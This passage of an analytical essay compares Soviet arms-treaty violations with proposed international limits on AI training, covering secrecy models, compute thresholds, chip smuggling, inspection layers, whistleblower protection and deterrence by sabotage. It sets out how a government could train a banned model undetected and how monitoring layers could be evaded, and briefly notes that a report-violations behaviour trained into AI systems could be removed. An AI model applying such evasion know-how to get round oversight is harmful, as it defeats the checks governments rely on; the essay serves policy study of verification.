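Secrecy toward the outside world is harder to explain, because the program employed so many people. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) proposes a simple model of how long a large group can keep a secret. Grimes built the model to test claims such as a faked moon landing, but it also shows why the number of people who understood the Soviet program matters so much.

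The model gives each person the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that the secret lasts t years is then

S = exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes's lowest estimate of p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, is 4.09 in a million. If the Soviet program had 65,000 staff, the highest common estimate, the chance of a year without a leak was about 77 percent. Grimes's formula then gives the secret a 3.8 percent chance of surviving the 14 years from 1975, when the treaty came into force, to 1989, when Pasechnik defected. Multiplying the yearly chances together gives 2.4 percent. The results differ because Grimes treats the yearly probability of a leak as a continuous rate, which slightly understates the risk for large groups.

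Most of those 65,000 people did not officially know what the work was for. At Vector, about 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know. If the same share applied everywhere, about 464 people knew, and the chance of keeping the secret for 14 years rises to 97 percent.

| People counted | Leaks per million people per year | Chance of 14 years' secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 4.09 | 3.8% |
| 464 | 4.09 | 97% |
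| 464 | 245 | 22% |

The last row uses Grimes's highest estimate of p, which he took from a scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI. The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the choice of rate, and the lower rate is a poor match here. Grimes derived the lower rate from the American internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. He assumed the program had an even chance of exposure within six years and divided the risk among 30,000 people. The arithmetic is correct, but 30,000 was the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and Grimes acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew about the program. He chose the large number to be generous to the conspirators whose stories he was testing.

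The calculation is inconsistent because it counts everyone at the American agency but only the cleared people in the Soviet program. If only one in 140 of the agency's staff knew, the same share as at Vector, each of them must have been about 140 times more likely to leak than the calculation assumes. At that rate, the 464 Soviet insiders have the same 3.8 percent chance of a leak as the original 65,000 people. The result depends strongly on who counts as knowing, but we can't conclude from this that the Soviet secret was safe. The 464 is also probably too low, since it is based on one institute and many uncleared specialists must have guessed the secret.

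*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed an error in the formula for groups that grow or shrink. The error does not affect the Soviet example, which assumes a constant number of people.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated his leak rates from three very different scandals, all of which became public. Secrets that are still being kept can't be included, so the estimates may be too high. One of the three, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, was hardly a secret, because its researchers published their results in medical journals. Grimes also treats everyone as equally likely to talk, but a Soviet scientist who lived under KGB supervision and could rarely travel abroad had fewer chances to leak than Snowden did.

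In Grimes's model, one leak is enough to make a conspiracy fail, and this is the assumption that fits the Soviet cases worst. Grimes kept it in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Emigres reported the Sverdlovsk accident within about six months, but American experts were still arguing about it nine years later. Mirzayanov described the Novichok program in a Moscow newspaper in 1992, and Russia kept the agents for at least another quarter of a century. Hagen argues that a conspiracy may need only plausible deniability, and these cases support him. By the model's definition, the secrecy around the Soviet biological program failed in 1979, but it still protected the program for another decade.

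Grimes's general conclusion is more reliable than his percentages. He thinks secrets last mainly because few people know them, not because people are good at keeping quiet. The cover stories limited how many people knew and made those who did talk easier to dismiss.

### The risk of detection

A low risk of detection fits the table better than the other three explanations. The programs that outsiders could see ended, while the two they could hardly see continued. American intelligence about Soviet biological weapons was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s, according to the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The leaders who approved the expansion could reasonably expect it to go undetected.

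But detection alone did not end either project quickly. The Soviet biological program continued for more than two years after Pasechnik told the British about it, and the radar stood for six years after an American satellite photographed it.

The response to detection was at least as important as detection itself. Soviet and Russian leaders gave up a violation when other governments could prove it openly and were withholding something the leaders wanted. The United States could describe the radar in public, and in August 1988 it made any treaty on strategic weapons conditional on the radar's removal. Gorbachev wanted the treaty more than the radar. On biological weapons, the British and American governments had a defector's account that they chose not to publish, and they went on signing treaties and discussing loans. On the Novichoks, Russia had already joined the chemical weapons treaty,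 and no government used its right to demand an inspection.

Programs were also harder to end when ending them meant admitting a violation. The Soviet Union could give up the SS-20 without admitting one, and giving up the radar required only an embarrassing admission, but each new denial about biological weapons made the truth harder to tell. Nixon did not have this problem in 1969, because the American program was public and no treaty yet banned it.

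### How far these cases can be trusted

Five of the six programs were Soviet, and they were not independent. Zaikov, Yazov and Shevardnadze dealt with the radar, the missiles and the biological program in the same few years, so the habits of a few men or the pressures of one crisis could account for much of the pattern. The conditions also tend to occur together. Missiles and tanks were visible, legal and easy to trade, while the biological program was none of these, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

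Two comparisons are more useful. The Soviet government lied for years about the radar, which violated a treaty, as it did about biological weapons, but it still dismantled the radar, so a government can end a violation even after denying it. The Americans developed some of the same biological weapons as the Soviets and gave them up, so nothing about the weapons themselves made them impossible to abandon. The second comparison is looser, because the two countries differed in almost every other respect and Nixon acted before the treaty existed.

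Hagen's objection to Grimes also applies to the table. Historians can study only the programs that somebody revealed. Governments may have kept other programs hidden, or closed them before anyone noticed, and those would not appear here. Historians therefore cannot use these six cases to estimate how often governments cheat on arms treaties or how often they get caught.

Zilinskas notes that most documents on Nixon's reasons for ending the US biological weapons program are public, while the Soviet government's papers from the same years are still classified. Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the old Soviet offensive program. The account of Gorbachev's role relies heavily on papers that one official, Kataev, happened to keep, so a few more documents could change it considerably.

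A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The missile and tank builders lost, so strong lobbies do not always win. Gorbachev had Zaikov's letter and kept denying the program, so telling a leader the truth does not always make him stop. But these cases cannot show what would have happened if Bush had made the biological program public in 1990 and refused to sign the strategic arms treaty until it ended. Gorbachev might have closed it, or his generals might have moved against him a year earlier than they did.

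## What the Soviet cases imply for limits on AI

The Soviet government demolished its illegal radar because the United States could prove the violation and refused to sign new nuclear agreements until the radar was gone. Countries that agreed to limit AI would need equally strong evidence against a cheater. No such agreement is in force, but two groups of researchers worked out in 2025 what inspectors would need to look for.

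*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This nonprofit wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until someone can show that it is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers how to check compliance with a wider range of rules, such as a requirement to test models before releasing them. Most of its authors work at the research organization RAND.

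Both papers use Soviet history, mainly the nuclear treaties. Scher and colleagues also cite the Moscow center that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, and a 1992 American law that offered such scientists up to 750 visas. The comparisons below with Biopreparat, the radar and the Novichoks are inferences from the history and do not come from either paper.

### What a government could hide

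A banned AI project would need chips, electricity, buildings and skilled staff. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. They measure this work in operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and a large training run can use thousands of specialized chips for months. Running the finished model also takes chips, often the same ones.

Advanced AI chips would be hard to make in secret. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential for producing them. China's own supply is growing but still small. The biggest data centers are also hard to hide, because they need large power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. Private researchers can already estimate their size. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data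 center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Smaller sites are harder to find. The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for any run above 10^22. It measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that cost about $31,000 each in 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The table combines the draft treaty's estimates of training time and detectability with the electricity the chips alone would use, at 700 watts each.

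| H100 chips | Time to reach the banned level | Power for the chips | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 7 megawatts | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Difficult |

A government could therefore break the limit in twelve days with about $31 million of chips, at a site that foreign intelligence might never notice. But the limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many operations as the limit allows to train R1, a model that was close to the best available in 2025. A training run a hundred times over the limit would take more than three years on 1,000 chips, or about four months on 10,000, so the most serious violations would be the easiest to notice.

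Many chips have already left official channels. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, or about 96,000 at the 2025 price of an H100. The buyers were evading American export controls and may be using the chips for ordinary business. Even so, an inspector could not locate all the chips from sales records alone.

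Algorithms are much easier to hide than hardware. A better training method takes up almost no space, and the treaty proposal acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what a computation is for. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, simulate the weather or train a banned model. A data center that runs permitted models therefore resembles a Soviet mobilization plant, except that its operators could switch to banned work by loading different software.

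The Biological Weapons Convention had the same difficulty with judging purpose, and the draft treaty partly avoids it by setting a numerical limit on training. Anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. This is closer to the rule that made the Krasnoyarsk radar illegal because of its location. But the draft also lets officials approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The Soviet government defended Krasnoyarsk by citing a similar exception for space-tracking radars.

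### The layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the operator of a data center do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the operator also do work it didn't declare? Does the country have data centers it never declared? A cheater will choose whichever question is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

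They propose six layers of checking, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a signed record of the software they run | Hackers could probably defeat current versions |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
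| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work and repeat samples of it | Small violations could pass as measurement error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff get safe ways to report violations, and perhaps rewards | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about agreed subjects | Staff may lie convincingly |
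| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect a determined government could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Some designs would require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. Governments could set up the other three layers fairly quickly, and all three depend on people talking or making mistakes.

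AI companies employ enough people that a cheater would face a real risk of a leak. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Having many people involved doesn't guarantee a quick leak, since perhaps 464 people officially knew the purpose of the Soviet biological program. A secret AI project might need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering, but Baker and colleagues point out that it would probably still need managers and people to build and maintain the data center. They also suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations, but acknowledge that people running a secret project could remove this behavior.

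Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They chose this scope partly to keep inspectors away from small businesses and home computers, but they concede that a smaller deployment of an advanced model could still be dangerous.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Any fixed limit on computing power also becomes weaker over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. If a model needs C operations today, a model just as capable will need C/3^t after t years. It falls below a limit L when

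t = log(C/L) / log 3.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 9 × 10^24 operations today, nine times the draft treaty's limit. The table shows what happens if the limit stays the same. The last column shows how far the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to give the same protection as now.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Compared with the limit | Chips to allow without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
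| 0 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 times | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1 × 10^24 | Equal | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.33 × 10^24 | One third | 0.6 |

After two years, a developer could train the dangerous model without exceeding the limit. After about two and a half years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. By the same arithmetic, training a model as good as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would have fallen within the limit by about spring 2026.

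The real rate may be faster or less steady. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate when a developer is trying to match an ability others have already reached, as a cheating government often would be. At that rate, the model in the example would come under the limit in a little over six months. One commenter thought the post's estimate was too high. Progress can also jump with a single invention. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

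The cost of running models is falling faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents, a much steeper fall than average. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), covers five tests of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the test.

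The 13-fold figure is relevant to limits on using a model. It does not belong in the formula above because it partly reflects cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge, so it does not measure training. If a government secretly kept a banned model and needed $10 million of computing to use it for some purpose, the same job would cost about $770,000 a year later and $59,000 the year after that. A rule that covered only large, expensive deployments would soon stop covering that job.

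Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't hold a fixed limit indefinitely. They think verification could instead let governments see new abilities early and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. The draft treaty relies on lowering the limits and restricting research. Its chief official could lower a limit immediately, but after thirty days the change would need the approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block the change, even if the old limit had stopped working.

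### Who would resist from inside

AI companies have the most money at stake and would probably resist limits openly. Baker and colleagues describe American lobbyists who argued that strict safety rules would hand the country's lead to China, while people in China were saying that failure to develop was the greatest threat to security. Each country's industry can point to the other's, much as Soviet officers pointed to an American biological program. That program no longer existed, but the United States and China really are both developing advanced AI.

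The Soviet record suggests that secrecy is a more serious danger than open lobbying, since the influential missile builders lost while the secret biological program survived. A small classified AI project might be harder to end than a large company's public one.

Military and intelligence agencies are the most likely to have such projects. Scher and colleagues expect that these agencies may not want their data centers monitored at all, and their draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This is realistic, since armies are unlikely to give a rival's inspectors free access to their data centers. But it could give the most privacy to the organizations best able to cheat, as happened with Russia's military biological institutes.

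Intelligence agencies would also play a large part in judging whether the other side was cheating. The draft gives all the inspectors' information to the American and Chinese governments, whose intelligence services would help each country reach its own conclusions. An agency with its own secret AI project would have a reason to exaggerate the rival country's project, as Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength. Giving one organization both jobs would create this risk, but this is not a finding about any agency today.

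Individuals could evade some limits on AI without an agency's support. An engineer ordered to delete a costly model might keep a copy, much as Nathan Gordon kept the CIA's shellfish toxin, and a copy would be easier to hide than containers of toxin in a freezer.

Officials could also comply with an agreement on paper by reclassifying what it limits, as the Soviet high command did when it moved three army divisions into the navy. To prevent some of this, the draft treaty forbids countries to split up or reassign chips to avoid the 16-chip rule, and it defines a group of chips by their location and network connections. A company could not escape inspection by registering half of its data center under another name, a method that worked for the Russians at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

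### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists put more weight on threats than on inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which major powers hold back from destabilizing AI projects because they expect rivals to sabotage them. They compare it to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centers or chip factories. The threat alone might lead governments to police their own AI projects.

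The Soviet history suggests an objection to such threats. To make them credible, a government would need permanent units that spied on foreign data centers and stood ready to disable them. Those units would depend on the rivalry for their budgets and careers. They might oppose an agreement that let inspectors find their hidden access to a rival's computers, or tell their leaders that the rival was still cheating. The units might also outlast the threat that justified them, as the MiG-25 program did. Governments that feared sabotage would also have a reason to bury their data centers or spread them out, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

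A government that expects an attack on its data centers has a good reason to prove that the centers are harmless, and admitting inspectors may be the easiest way to do it. Similarly, Soviet generals accepted foreign inspectors in 1987 because they wanted to get rid of the Pershing II missiles.

Iran's nuclear program, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for using force, offers some support to both views. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of its centrifuges in 2010 with malicious software called Stuxnet. The sabotage evidently did not make an agreement impossible, since Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015 and the UN lifted most of its sanctions. But the agreement did not end attacks permanently, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

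The threat is more likely to lead to inspections if the threatened government knows how to end it, as Moscow did in the dispute over the radar. The draft treaty allows military action as a last resort, but requires the attacker to publish its conditions for stopping and to stop once the other country meets them. Without a rule like this, the agencies that carried out the sabotage would have too much say in when to stop. Threats also have little effect on a project that nobody has found, so a government that relied on sabotage would need much of the information that inspectors need.

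### Protecting insiders

Most of what is known about the Soviet biological and Novichok programs came from people who had worked in them. The draft treaty would protect such people much better than Soviet or Russian law did. It covers employees, officials, suppliers and their families, cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting a violation, and has member countries offer them asylum. Punishing them would break the treaty. Paying whistleblowers was also considered, but governments might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence someone without the inspectors noticing.

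Workers could more easily report violations of a limit on chips than violations of a ban based on purpose. Most of the staff at Vector did not officially know that they were working on weapons, but an electrician could expose a secret data center by reporting that it was full of chips and not on the official list, without knowing what the chips were computing.

Somebody also has to act on the report. Vil Mirzayanov's account of the Novichoks did not prompt any government to demand an inspection. The draft treaty could make this problem worse, because a short-notice inspection would need the consent of every council member. The United States or China could therefore block a search of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a UN investigation of its laboratories. It would be better to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection, although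 governments would still have to be willing to do so.

### Inspectors the host does not control

The draft treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors in the data center for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Both would have to approve a run in writing after checking its code against a list of permitted methods. Auditors from the two countries would also work inside organizations that seemed especially likely to do forbidden research. American regulators already keep two permanent inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

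This would be much better than the Soviet arrangements, under which Biopreparat's managers reported on their own progress and Alibek chose the institutes that foreigners could see. Other parts of the plan are weaker. The inspected country would have to approve the members of a short-notice inspection team and could use this to delay, though the treaty organization is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors. The plan also caps these inspections at 20 a year in each country. A country with hundreds of suspicious buildings could wait for inspectors to use up that number, even though it seems generous compared with the four visits allowed in each round in Russia.

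The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, the same notice that Russian institutes received in the 1990s. Inspectors could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, so it would be difficult to remove 1,000 chips, which fill about 125 ordinary servers. Staff could much more quickly erase the records of what the chips had done, so inspectors would need copies of those records kept where the host country could not reach them.

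AI companies will worry about their secrets, as American drug companies did after the Russian visits to Pfizer, and governments should take this seriously. There may be a technical solution. Some chips have a feature, Confidential Computing, that can let an inspector run an agreed test on a model and see the result without seeing the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions, so inspectors should not rely on them yet.

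### Independent advice, money and limits on research

Leaders would also need a way to check on their own agencies, which Gorbachev had for missiles but not for biological weapons. A president or party leader who signed an AI treaty should have a few advisers who work outside the military and intelligence services and are cleared to see every government AI project. Scher and colleagues recommend that the United States run its AI strategy from the White House and set up a team to assess new models. Either step could help a president understand what companies are doing, but neither would guarantee access to a secret military project. Good advice alone would not be enough, as Gorbachev's response to Zaikov's letter showed.

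Money can make compliance easier. Under the draft's proposals, governments would buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who move chips into monitored buildings. Owners could keep their chips there and continue running existing models. Most AI companies would then resemble the Soviet missile factories, which lost some products but could make others. A laboratory that exists mainly to build superintelligence would be closer to Biopreparat, with more to lose from an agreement.

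Paying scientists may work less well for AI than it did in Russia, where the civilian institutes badly needed Western grants. Leading AI researchers are not desperate for money, and a secret government project, like Russia's military institutes, would not depend on foreign funds. But Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. That is few enough that governments could offer them well-paid work on permitted uses of AI and would quickly notice if many of them disappeared from public life.

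Limits on research are the hardest remedy to judge. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not cover research, the draft AI treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods designed to avoid detection. The example above shows how quickly a cap on computing power could become useless without such limits.

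But a ban on research would again depend on the purpose of the work. The draft encourages work on drug discovery, robots and other specific uses, but the same mathematical idea may improve both a drug-discovery program and a general model. Officials would have to decide which work was forbidden, and a government that wanted to cheat could describe its project as medical. A broad ban would also stop much useful science. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and think they are necessary only because the danger is so great. They are probably right that a limit on computing power alone would fail within a few years. Their evidence that inspectors could enforce a research ban against a determined government is much weaker, because inspectors would rely on interviews, employment records and informers, which might catch a large program but could easily miss a small one.

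### Objections to the comparison

Private companies build most advanced AI, while the Soviet weapons programs belonged to the state. Secrets are harder to keep in private companies because employees can change jobs, talk to reporters and sue their employers, and competitors watch each other closely. But a government could still hire companies to do secret work, as the US Army did for its biological program. Ordinary business would also provide a better cover story than Biopreparat had, because a cloud computing company buying chips would not look suspicious.

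Open societies also expose more of their own violations, such as the CIA's hidden toxin. Under an agreement between the United States and China, whistleblowers and journalists would probably reveal more about American cheating than about Chinese cheating. American negotiators would therefore want technical checks that do not depend on people speaking freely, but engineers have not finished developing them.

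Another difficulty is that AI changes much faster than Soviet weapons did. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He describes political institutions as very slow by comparison. The Soviet government took about ten months to tell American diplomats where in Sverdlovsk its biological institute was. The draft AI treaty requires an explanation within five days, but 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in twelve days, so even a prompt inquiry might come too late.

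Progress has also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025 the draft concentrated on training, on the view that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. It warned that if models became able to automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which would be more intrusive and harder to check. Models that write most of the code at the leading companies are much closer to that point. Fast progress does help negotiators in one way if they act early, because a new AI project would have fewer defenders than Biopreparat had when Gorbachev faced the question of closing it. By then Biopreparat had existed for more than fifteen years, and thousands of people had built careers there.

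The best-supported objection is that countries have kept many arms treaties. Soviet crews destroyed their intermediate-range missiles on schedule, and Russia destroyed the chemical weapons it had declared. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it is an unusually poor guide to what a well-designed treaty can do. Limits on chips and data centers could resemble the agreements that worked, because inspectors would count large objects in known places. Even successful treaties may not last, though. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would also stop observing the treaty.
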